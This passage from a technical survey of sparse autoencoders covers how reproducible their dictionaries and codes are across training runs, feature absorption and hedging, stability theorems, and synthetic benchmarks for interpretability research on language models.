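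| Model, independent random atoms | Squared error | Mean matched cosine | Support overlap, SAE encoder | Support overlap, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.447 | 0.606 | 0.113 | 0.172 |
| Signed features | 0.318 | 0.935 | 0.487 | 0.914 |
| Signed features and penalty | 0.318 | 0.933 | 0.487 | 0.913 |
| All three changes | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.997 |

With signed features alone, the SAEs learned similar dictionaries but still disagreed on the codes. Matching pursuit found largely the same supports with both dictionaries, so most of the disagreement came from the encoder. The multi-step encoder removed this disagreement. It also improved the atoms, which fits the idea that errors in the codes and the dictionary reinforce each other during training.

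The TopK baseline was at a disadvantage because the true coefficients could be positive or negative. A TopK SAE would have needed 8,192 atoms to represent every feature in both directions, and it had 4,096. The large improvement from signed features may therefore not carry over to data whose features are mostly positive.

The conditioning penalty made almost no difference when the true atoms were random, because random atoms are already well spread. When the true atoms came in clusters, the penalty raised the encoder's overlap from 0.393 to 0.497, and adding the multi-step encoder raised it to 0.873.

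### Agreement on real activations

Nelson and colleagues then trained SAEs of the same size on activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M, with k = 40.

| Model, Pythia-160M | Squared error | Mean matched cosine | Support overlap, SAE encoder | Support overlap, matching pursuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 | 0.350 |
| Signed features | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 | 0.398 |
| Signed features and penalty | 0.179 | 0.858 | 0.526 | 0.472 |
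| All three changes | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 | 0.343 |

An overlap of 0.398 between two codes with 40 active atoms each means that about 23 atoms match. About 31 match with signed features, and about 22 with all three changes. So the multi-step encoder gave the most accurate reconstructions and the least reproducible codes. It also reduced the overlap on the vision model DINOv2, from 0.585 to 0.356.

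Nelson and colleagues attribute the low agreement mainly to optimisation. The multi-step encoder's lower error shows that it can represent better solutions, but training from different seeds may lead to different solutions. The fall in the mean matched cosine to 0.797 supports this. They also note that 4,096 atoms may be too few to represent the activations properly.

Another possibility is that real activations have no single best dictionary of this kind. The synthetic data had a perfect solution, and any run that reduced the error almost to zero had to end up near it. On Pythia, the error only fell from 0.179 to 0.148, so many different dictionaries could fit about equally well. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

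The comparison with matching pursuit also came out differently on real activations, where the trained encoders agreed with each other more than matching pursuit did. Replacing them with a better solver would therefore not by itself make the codes more reproducible. Matching pursuit is sensitive to near-ties because one different choice changes the residual and can affect every later choice. Two linear encoders trained on the same data may resemble each other more closely, but their agreement does not make their codes correct.

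The penalty raised matching pursuit's overlap from 0.398 to 0.472 even though the dictionaries became slightly less alike, which supports the claim that conditioning affects codes separately from dictionary similarity. However, the SAE encoder's overlap fell from 0.631 to 0.526.

Many of the mismatched atoms may be weak. With signed features, about nine of the 40 active atoms have no active counterpart in the other code. If all atoms were equally strong, these mismatches alone would produce a difference of about 0.67 relative to the code's norm, but the measured difference was 0.212. Reading only the strongest atoms may therefore be more reproducible than reading all the active ones.

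More reproducible codes were not more useful on standard tests. The SAE with signed features alone agreed best across seeds on Pythia, but it did slightly worse than TopK at detecting known concepts (0.906 compared with 0.909) and worse at removing a misleading correlation from a classifier (0.330 compared with 0.381). Nelson and colleagues suggest that the removal test may favour TopK because the test sets coefficients to zero, which more clearly means "absent" when coefficients cannot be negative.

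### The effect of the remaining reconstruction error

Theorem 3.6 promises nearly identical codes as the reconstruction error approaches zero, but the errors on Pythia are far from zero. The theorem requires

ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α/(8√k(α + 2)), with α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

ζ measures the variety among the k inputs used to match two subspaces. It is the smallest singular value of the matrix of those inputs' codes, so it cannot exceed the length of any one code.

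Suppose inputs have length 1 and k = 40. Even with δ = 0 and the most varied codes, the ceiling is about 0.0066. With δ = 0.75, which is typical for random atoms in 768 dimensions, it is about 0.002. The most accurate SAE on Pythia had a mean squared error of 0.148, so its typical error was about 0.38, nearly 60 times the higher ceiling. The theorem also requires the bound to hold for every input, whereas the measured value is an average.

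The proof guarantees a far lower ceiling. The second SAE might use any of about 10⁹⁶ supports, and the proof depends on enough varied inputs sharing one of them. At this size, the guaranteed ζ is less than 10^(−3,900) times the bound on code length. Real data may contain much more varied inputs that share a support, but researchers would have to find them to justify a larger ζ.

At the error levels SAEs reach today, lowering the error therefore does not necessarily make the codes more reproducible. The drop in overlap on Pythia does not contradict the theorem, because none of the models tested there met its conditions. The conditions are also stricter than necessary, since the synthetic experiment with an overlap of 0.997 had a typical error of about 0.03, several times the ceiling.

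### Measured dictionary error and the Lasso theorem

The matched cosines also allow a comparison with Mehta and Gray's theorem. Two unit-length atoms with cosine c are √(2 − 2c) apart. For the TopK SAEs on Pythia, the mean cosine of 0.813 gives a mean squared distance of 0.374, so at least one matched pair is √0.374 ≈ 0.61 or more apart. The dictionary error ε is at least as large as the error in any single atom. Hence

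ε ≥ 0.61

Nelson and colleagues chose the matching of atoms with the highest mean cosine, so no other matching would give a smaller lower bound by this method. The bounds on λ and the margin keep the permissible radius in Mehta and Gray's theorem below 1/43 ≈ 0.023. The measured error is at least 26 times that value, and more than 3,000 times the limit of 0.00019 at λ = 0.2. With signed features, the dictionary error is still at least 0.50.

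The guarantee therefore does not cover these dictionaries, even if we replace their TopK encoders with the Lasso. This does not prove that their codes are unstable, because the theorem's conditions are sufficient for stability but not necessary. In the best synthetic experiment, the supports were almost identical even though the mean cosine of 0.999 implies a dictionary error of at least 0.03, which is also above 1/43. The evidence of instability on Pythia-160M comes from the codes themselves, since changing the seed of a TopK SAE replaced about 17 of the 40 active atoms.

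## Systematic dictionary errors in experiments with known features

The stability theorems cover small dictionary errors of any kind. SAE training can also produce large errors. Some of these lower the training loss, so more data and better optimisation do not remove them. Researchers study large errors mostly on artificial data, where they know the true features and can compare them with the learned atoms.

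### Merging features that occur together

An L1 penalty can favour merging features that often occur together, as the earlier example of two features in a plane showed. If two orthogonal features of strength 1 always occur together, the code has an L1 norm of 2 with the true atoms and √2 ≈ 1.41 with a single merged atom, (0.71, 0.71). The merged code also uses one active atom instead of two.

The merged atom is arguably correct here only because neither feature occurs alone, so nothing in the data suggests two features. In the earlier example of music and jazz, music also occurs without jazz. The input is (1, 1) for jazz and (1, 0) for other music, so the L1 norms with the true atoms are 2 and 1. Replacing the jazz atom with the merged atom lowers the norm for jazz to 1.41 and leaves the norm for other music at 1, and both reconstructions are still exact.

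The music atom is now correct, but it is active only on music that isn't jazz. On jazz, the merged atom does all the work. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this error feature absorption. They proved that the L1 norm falls steadily as the specific atom takes in more of the general feature. Their proof lets the specific atom grow longer, which makes its coefficient look cheaper. If all atoms have length 1 and the specific atom points along f₂ + δf₁, where f₁ is the general feature and f₂ the specific one, the L1 norm for an input with both features is

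1 − δ + √(1 + δ²)

This also falls steadily, from 2 at δ = 0 to 1.41 at δ = 1. Gradient descent can therefore move downhill all the way from the true dictionary to the absorbed one.

The merged atom is 0.77 away from the true jazz atom, about 33 times the upper limit of 1/43 on Mehta and Gray's permissible radius. A better encoder does not help, because even the exact Lasso code for jazz under the absorbed dictionary leaves the music atom inactive. That atom's correlation with the residual is only 0.71λ, below the λ needed to activate it.

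### Absorption in trained autoencoders

Chanin and colleagues tested this with four orthogonal features of strength 1 in 50 dimensions. One feature occurred in 25% of inputs and the others in 5% each. An SAE with four atoms and an L1 penalty recovered all four features when they were independent. When one of the rare features occurred only when the common one did, the SAE learned the absorbed dictionary.

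They then let the strength of the general feature vary. The general atom no longer switched off completely, as these coefficients show:

| Strength of general feature | Strength of specific feature | General atom | Specific atom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

If the atoms have length 1, a coefficient of 1.27 implies that the specific atom supplies about 0.78 of the general feature whenever the atom is active. The general atom supplies the rest and becomes inactive when the general feature's strength falls below 0.78. This mixing puts the specific atom at a distance of about 0.65 from its true direction.

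Absorption can occur even when the hierarchy is imperfect. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general atom's coefficient still fell from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both. In the same calculation, the specific atom was 0.31 from the true feature. Absorption also occurred without an L1 penalty, in a BatchTopK SAE. This variant of TopK limits the average number of active atoms over a batch, so the number can differ between inputs. Using one atom instead of two leaves room under the limit for another, which improves the reconstruction.

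Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a language model using a property that is easy to check, the first letter of a word. They used Gemma-2-2B and Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs released by Google DeepMind. One atom appeared to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of activations that are correct with the share of true cases found, and 1 is perfect.) But this atom was inactive on the word "short", and an atom specific to that word was active instead.

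The "short" atom had a cosine of only 0.12 with the direction that a linear probe used for S, about a fifth of the main atom's cosine, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of that direction. Setting it to zero affected the model's ability to name the first letter far more than removing any other atom. This effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe's direction from the atom, so the information about S came from the atom's component along that direction.

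They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably undercounts absorption, because it includes only cases where the main atoms are completely inactive and a single other atom has a dominant effect.

Absorption is related to feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces a general atom with several narrower ones. One Gemma Scope SAE, for example, had one atom for words starting with a capital L and another for words starting with a lowercase l. Splitting is less of a problem for interpretation than absorption, because a reader can find both atoms and together they cover the letter. With absorption, the general atom has exceptions that a reader would not guess from the examples that activate it most strongly.

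### Dictionaries with too few atoms

Making the dictionary smaller reduces absorption but causes a different error. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained SAEs with a single atom on data with two orthogonal features. When the features were independent, the atom represented one and ignored the other, which is the ideal result, although the SAE's learned centre included the other feature at its average strength.

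When the second feature occurred in a fifth of the inputs containing the first, and in no others, the atom mixed the two. The atom's cosine with the second feature was about a quarter of its cosine with the first. This is predictable, because with one atom and no penalty, squared error is lowest when the atom points in the direction with the largest average squared projection, as in PCA. That direction is 13 degrees from the first feature here, a distance of 0.23. If the second feature were present in three quarters of the inputs containing the first, the angle would be 40 degrees and the distance 0.69.

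The code changes too. The coefficient of the 13-degree atom rises from 0.97 when the first feature occurs alone to 1.20 when both features occur, so a reader would think the first feature had become stronger.

Chanin and colleagues call this feature hedging. It requires only correlation between features, so it should be more common than absorption. If two features are negatively correlated, the atom takes on a negative component of the feature missing from the dictionary. A strong L1 penalty prevented hedging when the correlation was positive and each feature could occur alone, but it did not help with negative correlations or hierarchies. Adding a second atom solved the problem for features that were correlated but not hierarchical, whereas in a hierarchy it leads to absorption instead.

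To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2B, they added 64 atoms to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old atoms contained parts of the features that the new atoms represent, the old atoms should lose those parts during this training. The old atoms did lose them, by more than random directions would explain. The effect was strongest in SAEs with 4,096 atoms or fewer, but was still present at 65,536 atoms, the largest size tested.

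### The wrong number of active atoms

A dictionary with enough atoms can still learn incorrect ones if too few may be active at once. For example, suppose two orthogonal features of strength 1 are each present in half of all inputs, independently of each other, and only one atom may be active. The true atoms leave a squared error of 1 when both features are present, so the average error is 0.25. Turning one atom 32 degrees towards the other feature reduces the average to 0.095. The turned atom is then at a distance of 0.55 from the true one, and it is the only atom used for inputs that contain both features.

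In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) prove a general version of this result for an SAE without offsets whose encoder weights equal its atoms. Suppose atom i is active and feature j is present, but the limit on active atoms excludes atom j. Tilting atom i towards feature j by a small amount t lowers the squared error on that input by about 2t times the product of the strengths of atom i and feature j. It raises the error on other inputs only by order t². For small enough t the total error therefore falls, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum.

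In their experiments, mixing depended on correlation between the features. They used five orthogonal features, with an average of two active at a time. An SAE that also averaged two active atoms recovered all five features. They then started another SAE at the true dictionary but lowered its average to 1.8. Training moved it away from that dictionary, and its atoms picked up positive components of positively correlated features and negative components of negatively correlated ones. With an average below 1.7, the atoms bore almost no resemblance to the true features. Uncorrelated features did not mix, although the theorem predicts that they should. The difference may arise because the theorem leaves out the SAE's learned centre. Subtracting each feature's average leaves only the deviations from it.

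A larger experiment used 50 features, with an average of 11 active. When limited to five active atoms, the trained SAE had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the true dictionary under the same limit, but every learned atom mixed features. Allowing 18 active atoms also produced mixtures, though many atoms remained correct. Lowering the limit from 20 to 11 during training still gave the right features, whereas raising it from 2 to 11 left many wrong.

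The correct number is unknown in a real model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose using the average absolute cosine over all pairs of atoms as a diagnostic. Atoms that share parts of the same features are similar, so the average should rise as mixing gets worse. In the 50-feature experiment, the average was lowest at the correct value of 11.

On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the average cosine between atoms rose sharply once the number of active atoms fell below about 200, and sparse probes worked best near that point. Most public SAEs that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso checked had fewer than 100 active atoms. But for one Gemma layer the average was nearly flat over a wide range above 200, so they recommend the diagnostic mainly for ruling out values that are clearly too low. A low average also does not show that the atoms are correct, because any orthonormal dictionary scores zero, even one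 rotated far from the true features.

### Matryoshka autoencoders

Matryoshka SAEs, described in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), are the best-known remedy for absorption. They consist of several nested dictionaries trained together. The first might contain 128 atoms, and the second those 128 plus 384 more. Each dictionary must reconstruct the input on its own, which, according to *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), encourages early atoms to represent general features and later ones to specialise.

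In the music example, suppose the smallest dictionary contains only the music atom. For a jazz input, it leaves a squared error of 1 if the atom is active and 2 if it is inactive. Switching the atom off now increases the error, which counteracts absorption. However, the smallest dictionary has too few atoms, so hedging also occurs and tilts the music atom towards jazz.

Chanin and colleagues tried to balance the two errors by giving the smaller dictionaries less weight in the loss. In a toy model with one general feature and three equally common special cases, a weight of 0.25 gave an almost perfect SAE. When the special cases had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all of them, although a weight of 0.17 left only slight errors.

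Ten SAEs were trained on Gemma-2-2B for each setting. Giving each dictionary about three quarters of the weight of the next larger one produced the best results on several measures. This weighting beat both ordinary SAEs and unweighted Matryoshka SAEs on sparse probing, feature splitting and targeted probe perturbation. Targeted probe perturbation removes atoms linked to one class and tests whether only the probe for that class gets worse. On spurious correlation removal, another test of how well SAEs separate concepts, putting more weight on the smaller dictionaries worked better.

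These last two measures have since proved unreliable. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that scores on both fell as training progressed when the test removed 500 atoms. Sparse probing did better in the audit, especially a version with 113 datasets. But when Chanin compared four similar Matryoshka SAEs on the standard single-atom probing test, a different one scored highest for each of three seeds. Averaging over ten runs, as in the hedging study, reduces this noise but doesn't help if the test measures the wrong thing.

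### Larger synthetic benchmarks

Artificial data provide a more direct test of Matryoshka SAEs. For *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built a data set of 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 active at a time. About two thirds of the features belong to hierarchies, and they are correlated and differ in frequency. The SAEs have 4,096 atoms, because the researchers expect real models to have more features than any SAE has atoms.

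Matryoshka SAEs matched the true features best, both in the directions of their atoms and in when those atoms were active. Their highest average F1 score was about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained information that the SAEs failed to extract. Allowing more active atoms let SAEs detect more of the times a feature was present, but also produced more false activations.

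In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment without most of the difficulties described so far. The data had 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. Each SAE had 3,200 atoms and the same average number active. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance in the data. Only three of the 3,200 features had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with any BatchTopK atom.

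When the features differed widely in frequency, as they probably do in real models, TopK recovered 43% of them and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but they mainly recovered the most common features, so a user looking for a rare one would probably not find it. The Matryoshka design therefore helps with hierarchies but does not make recovery reliable in general.

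### Whether artificial data are a fair test

The artificial features in these experiments are linear, often independent, and chosen by the experimenter. In language models, some features are not single directions, and nobody knows how many features there are or how strongly they are correlated. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge these limits and add that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate. But they argue that SAEs rely on the assumption that features are sparse and linear, so a method that fails when this assumption holds exactly is unlikely to succeed when it holds only roughly.

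This reply is convincing only if the artificial case is easier. By the earlier estimate of √(k/n), interference between features is about 0.45 in Korznikov and colleagues' data and 0.21 in SynthSAEBench. Crowding that a larger model would not have may explain part of the failure on the first dataset. But it cannot explain all of it, because TopK recovered almost every feature from the same data when all the features were equally common.

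Absorption best supports the reply, since a four-feature toy model reproduces a pattern also found in Gemma-2-2B. Successes on artificial data are weaker evidence. For example, the SAE design that gave Nelson and colleagues almost identical codes across seeds on synthetic data gave the least reproducible codes on Pythia-160M.

### Reconstruction and sparsity as evidence

Low reconstruction error and high sparsity do not show that a dictionary is nearly right. In the 50-feature experiment, the true dictionary has higher reconstruction error than the learned one whenever the number of active atoms is too low, so someone comparing the two on the usual plot of error against active atoms would reject the true dictionary.

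A better encoder can make the mismatch worse. In SynthSAEBench, SAEs that choose their atoms by matching pursuit had the best reconstructions but matched the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions, so that features overlapped more, these SAEs reconstructed the data better but matched the true features even less well. The encoder used accidental overlaps between features to fit the data.

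On real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with baselines whose atoms or encoder stayed at or near random values. The baselines explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for the trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, compared with 0.90, and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72. In one baseline, each atom could move as long as its cosine with its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or above. Under this constraint, an atom that starts at right angles to a feature can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, which leaves a Euclidean distance of about 0.89 between their unit vectors.

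## What repeated training on real models shows

A real model's true features are unknown, but researchers can train the same SAE several times from different seeds and compare the dictionaries. If the data and the training method determine the dictionary, the runs should produce the same atoms, apart from their order and sign.

### Ways of comparing two dictionaries

Comparisons usually start from the cosine between every atom in one dictionary and every atom in the other. The simplest summary finds each first-dictionary atom's highest cosine with any atom in the second, then averages these values. Several atoms can share the same nearest neighbour, so if the first dictionary contains three near-copies of an atom that the second contains once, all three score close to 1. A feature that only the second dictionary contains does not affect the score.

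One-to-one matching avoids this problem by finding the pairing of atoms with the highest total cosine similarity. An atom without a real counterpart still gets a partner, so being paired doesn't by itself show that two atoms agree. On trained SAEs, the two methods usually give similar results. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) switched from nearest neighbours to one-to-one matching in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and obtained almost the same set of matched atoms (IoU 0.978).

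The choice of summary statistic matters more. An average cosine of 0.8 could mean that every pair is fairly similar, or that about 77% of the atoms are identical and the rest are no more alike than random directions. For 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions, random directions have a nearest-neighbour cosine of about 0.14. Counting the atoms above a threshold removes this ambiguity, but the result depends on the threshold. The usual value, 0.7, allows an angle of almost 46 degrees, so two atoms at right angles can both match the same third atom.

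With many runs, researchers can also estimate how often an individual atom recurs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each atom in one SAE, they recorded the fraction of the other 95 SAEs that contained an atom with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. They call an atom stable if this fraction is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%.

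### How much two runs agree

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found little agreement between two TopK SAEs with 32,768 atoms, both trained on the output of a feedforward layer in Pythia-160M. They matched the encoder rows and the decoder atoms separately, and counted an atom as shared only if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42% of their atoms, and SAEs with 131,072 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When they compared nine of the Pythia SAEs, about 35% of the atoms in a typical dictionary still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. They conclude that an SAE gives a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a universal list of the model's features.

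*Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) argues that high consistency is attainable and that researchers should report it routinely. The team trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 atoms on the residual stream of Pythia-160M. Across three seeds, the average absolute cosine after one-to-one matching was about 0.80. Similar atoms also tended to have similar meanings. A language model rated how closely the explanations of two matched atoms agreed, on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7.

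Part of the disagreement arises because one result is an average cosine and the other is a percentage of atoms. In Song and colleagues' data, 83% of pairs had a cosine above 0.58 and the average was 0.80, so between 46% and 83% of pairs exceeded 0.7, before any check on the encoder. The lower end is close to Paulo and Belrose's 42%.

The SAEs also differed. Song and colleagues used half as many atoms as Paulo and Belrose, which would raise overlap between seeds, because Paulo and Belrose found that it fell as they increased the number of atoms or the number active at once. Song and colleagues also chose the settings that gave the highest agreement, so their 0.80 is achievable with careful tuning but not typical of SAEs. Paulo and Belrose trained on 16 times as many tokens, which would raise their overlap instead, because overlap increases with training.

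Adding atoms can also increase agreement. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, going from 16,384 to 65,536 atoms raised the share of unstable atoms from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, but lowered it from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2.

Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK SAEs, while Song and colleagues found the reverse. Gerasimov and colleagues' results for layer 7 of GPT-2, with a dictionary of 16,384 atoms, support Paulo and Belrose's finding.

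| SAE type | Active atoms | Explained variance | Stable atoms | Unstable atoms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |

L1 gives more reproducible atoms than TopK here, but worse reconstruction. The atoms may agree better across runs because the L1 penalty can differ between dictionaries that have the same TopK loss.

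Song and colleagues may have found otherwise because their L1 SAEs had many rarely active atoms, which contributed little to the average cosine. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) reports that Paulo and Belrose have also suggested that different rates of dead atoms are part of the explanation. There is no reason to expect a dead atom to resemble any atom in another run.

### Which atoms recur

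In Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, about half the atoms were stable and 8% to 10% were unstable. To test how much each group matters, they set the coefficients of some stable atoms to zero, then did the same to four times as many unstable atoms, because unstable atoms are active less often. Removing the unstable atoms hardly changed the explained variance and only modestly affected GPT-2's next-word predictions. Removing the stable atoms did much more harm, even though far fewer were removed.

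The explanations for the two groups also differed. Unstable atoms often responded to spelling patterns, such as words beginning with "Tor", while stable atoms more often responded to phrases or grammatical roles, such as "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the explanations for unstable atoms and 11% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 classified atoms as stable or unstable with 88% accuracy from the text of their explanations alone.

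These tests removed random sets of atoms and averaged over many inputs, so an individual unstable atom could still matter for particular texts. Some atoms that Paulo and Belrose found in only one of two SAEs had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation scored 0.865 out of 1 in an automated test. The atom matched to it in the other SAE had an unrelated explanation, and the cosine similarity between the two was only 0.10.

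### Different atoms in the same subspace

Two dictionaries can cover the same part of the activation space without having any atoms in common. For example, one dictionary might consist of the three coordinate axes in three-dimensional space, and another of

(0.67, 0.67, −0.33), (−0.33, 0.67, 0.67), (0.67, −0.33, 0.67)

Both dictionaries are orthonormal apart from rounding, and both can reconstruct every point. But no atom in one has a cosine above 0.67 with any atom in the other, so no atoms would match at a threshold of 0.7.

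Gerasimov and colleagues think something similar happens to many unstable atoms. They estimated how many dimensions the stable and unstable atoms each use by computing their effective rank. Unstable atoms used about 450 to 500 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, while equally large sets of stable atoms used about 620. The main directions of one SAE's unstable atoms also accounted for another SAE's unstable atoms almost as well as those atoms' own main directions did.

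The unstable atoms of different runs therefore occupy a common region, but it is a large one. A subspace of 450 dimensions contains, on average, 59% of the squared length of a random vector in 768 dimensions, so knowing the subspace reveals little about the direction of any particular atom.

To test whether this mechanism could produce unstable atoms, they built an artificial dataset with 100 features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrestricted random directions, and the other 20 lay in a single plane. Each input was the sum of eight features. TopK SAEs recovered the 80 unrestricted features in almost every run, but the features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time. Many different sets of atoms can reconstruct points in a plane about equally well, so each run could settle on a different set.

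In this artificial setting, the reconstruction errors still contained information about the missing features. Consider an input x on which only one unstable atom is active, and let ĝ be its contribution to the reconstruction x̂. If the SAE has the other active features right, then

x − x̂ + ĝ

is approximately the true feature from the plane. Clustering these vectors over many inputs gave atoms closer to the true features. However, the method needs to know how many features lie in the plane, and when the researchers fixed the corrected atoms and retrained the encoder, reconstruction did not improve. They also caution that the artificial data show one way in which instability can arise, not that every unstable atom in a real model arises this way.

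Gerasimov and colleagues then pooled the atoms from several SAEs from different runs, dropped any atom with a cosine similarity of 0.7 or more to one already in the pool, and kept the 16,384 that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary SAE. It did slightly better on sparse probing (0.673 vs. 0.656) and automated interpretability (0.850 vs. 0.818), and slightly worse on two tests of how well SAEs separate concepts.

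Pooling can thus give more reproducible atoms with little loss in reconstruction, but it requires training several SAEs. The atoms were selected for their recurrence, so their high recurrence is not independent evidence that they are correct. Some atoms drifted towards less reproducible directions during the further training, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

### Similar performance with different atoms

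An SAE can perform well long before its atoms stabilize. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared them with reference SAEs trained on 500 million. On Gemma-2-2B, reconstruction and sparse probing were close to the reference even with small amounts of data. Other benchmark scores fluctuated as the data increased, with no consistent improvement.

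The atoms themselves changed much more. Ghosh and colleagues used Paulo and Belrose's definition of a shared atom, with these results for Gemma-2-2B:

| Training tokens | BatchTopK, same partner | BatchTopK, shared | ReLU, same partner | ReLU, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 66.6% | 2.2% | 76.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 80.2% | 16.9% | 83.1% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 83.5% | 28.9% | 85.3% | 47.3% |

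"Same partner" means the encoder and decoder matchings pick the same atom in the reference SAE, regardless of cosine similarity. This agreement is weak evidence that an atom and its partner share a meaning. One ReLU atom from the 5-million-token run responded to medical words such as disease names, while its partner in the reference SAE responded to mathematical expressions and code.

The experiment varies the amount of data, not the seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the matched atoms have the same position in both dictionaries. This would be very unlikely by chance among thousands of atoms, which suggests that those runs started from the same weights. If so, agreement could be even lower with new seeds.

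More data does not guarantee that repeated training produces the same dictionary. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the dictionaries from smaller and larger samples become identical as both samples grow, but only if training finds the best solution and every best solution has the same atoms. The theorem therefore assumes the uniqueness that repeated training is meant to test. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments, the share of unstable atoms fell early in training and then levelled off at about 8%, even with 10 billion tokens.

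### Why atoms in dense regions recur more

Training several SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs of reproducibility within a single run. They trained three TopK SAEs with 8,192 atoms on Pythia-70M for each setting, and called an atom stable if it had a match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both other runs. 64% of atoms were stable with 64 active atoms per token, 56% with 128, and 3% with 256. With 256 active atoms, 69% of atoms were dead, but even among the live ones only about 16% were stable.

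The best single predictor of whether an atom would recur was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between the atom and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Atoms with closer neighbours were more likely to recur. Crowding alone separated stable atoms from unstable ones with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.610 for how often an atom is active. Combining six statistics raised the AUC to 0.869. Song and colleagues also found that frequently active atoms were more consistent, but here frequency added nothing to the other five statistics.

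Lim and colleagues had expected atoms in crowded regions to be less stable across runs, because they would have more freedom to rotate. To test whether crowded atoms match better simply because they have more chances to match something, they randomly rotated the whole dictionary of the other run, which keeps its crowded regions but destroys any real correspondence. Crowding then predicted the best matches no better than chance. On the same text, the activations of stable atoms had a median correlation of 0.90 with those of their matched atoms, and almost no correlation with those of the second-best match. Lim and colleagues suggest that crowded regions may represent important concepts for which every run learns many atoms.

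This is consistent with the stability theorems, in which similar atoms make codes less stable, because the theorems assume that the dictionaries are already close and describe how the code changes, whereas crowding concerns whether an atom recurs at all. In the earlier example with two nearly parallel atoms, both had cosines above 0.9999 with their counterparts and would count as reproducible, yet one of them dropped out of the Lasso code. Conversely, small changes to either of the two orthonormal dictionaries in three dimensions have little effect on its codes, but the two dictionaries share no atoms.

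Crowded atoms are also not necessarily close to parallel, and near-duplicates were rare in Lim and colleagues' SAEs. Among the stable atoms, the most crowded tenth had more similar activations across runs than the most isolated tenth, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.87. But these correlations exclude the atoms that failed to recur. Codes can also differ considerably even when many atoms match, as they did in Nelson and colleagues' TopK SAEs, whose mean matched cosine was similar to Song and colleagues' figure.

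### Agreement as evidence

Comparing dictionaries trained from different seeds can reveal problems that automated explanations miss. Like Heap and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues obtained high automated scores on a transformer with random weights, in this case GPT-2. Few of the dictionary atoms recurred across seeds, whereas a large share did when the dictionaries were trained on the trained GPT-2. An atom that appears in nearly every run is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the dictionary's starting weights.

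A result that recurs across training runs may still be wrong, because the same error can occur in every run. PCA returns the same directions each time unless eigenvalues are tied, but those directions need not be features. Feature absorption lowers the training loss, so changing the seed does not prevent it.

Two training runs can disagree even when their atoms match true features well. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial datasets, the SAE had 160 atoms for 80 true features. The average cosine was 0.95 between the true features and their matching atoms, but only 0.77 between two runs, because each run used its surplus atoms differently. An SAE with too few atoms can also find different true features in different runs. But if two runs fit the data about equally well with different atoms, neither dictionary can be treated as the unique or complete list of features.

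### Attempts to make runs agree

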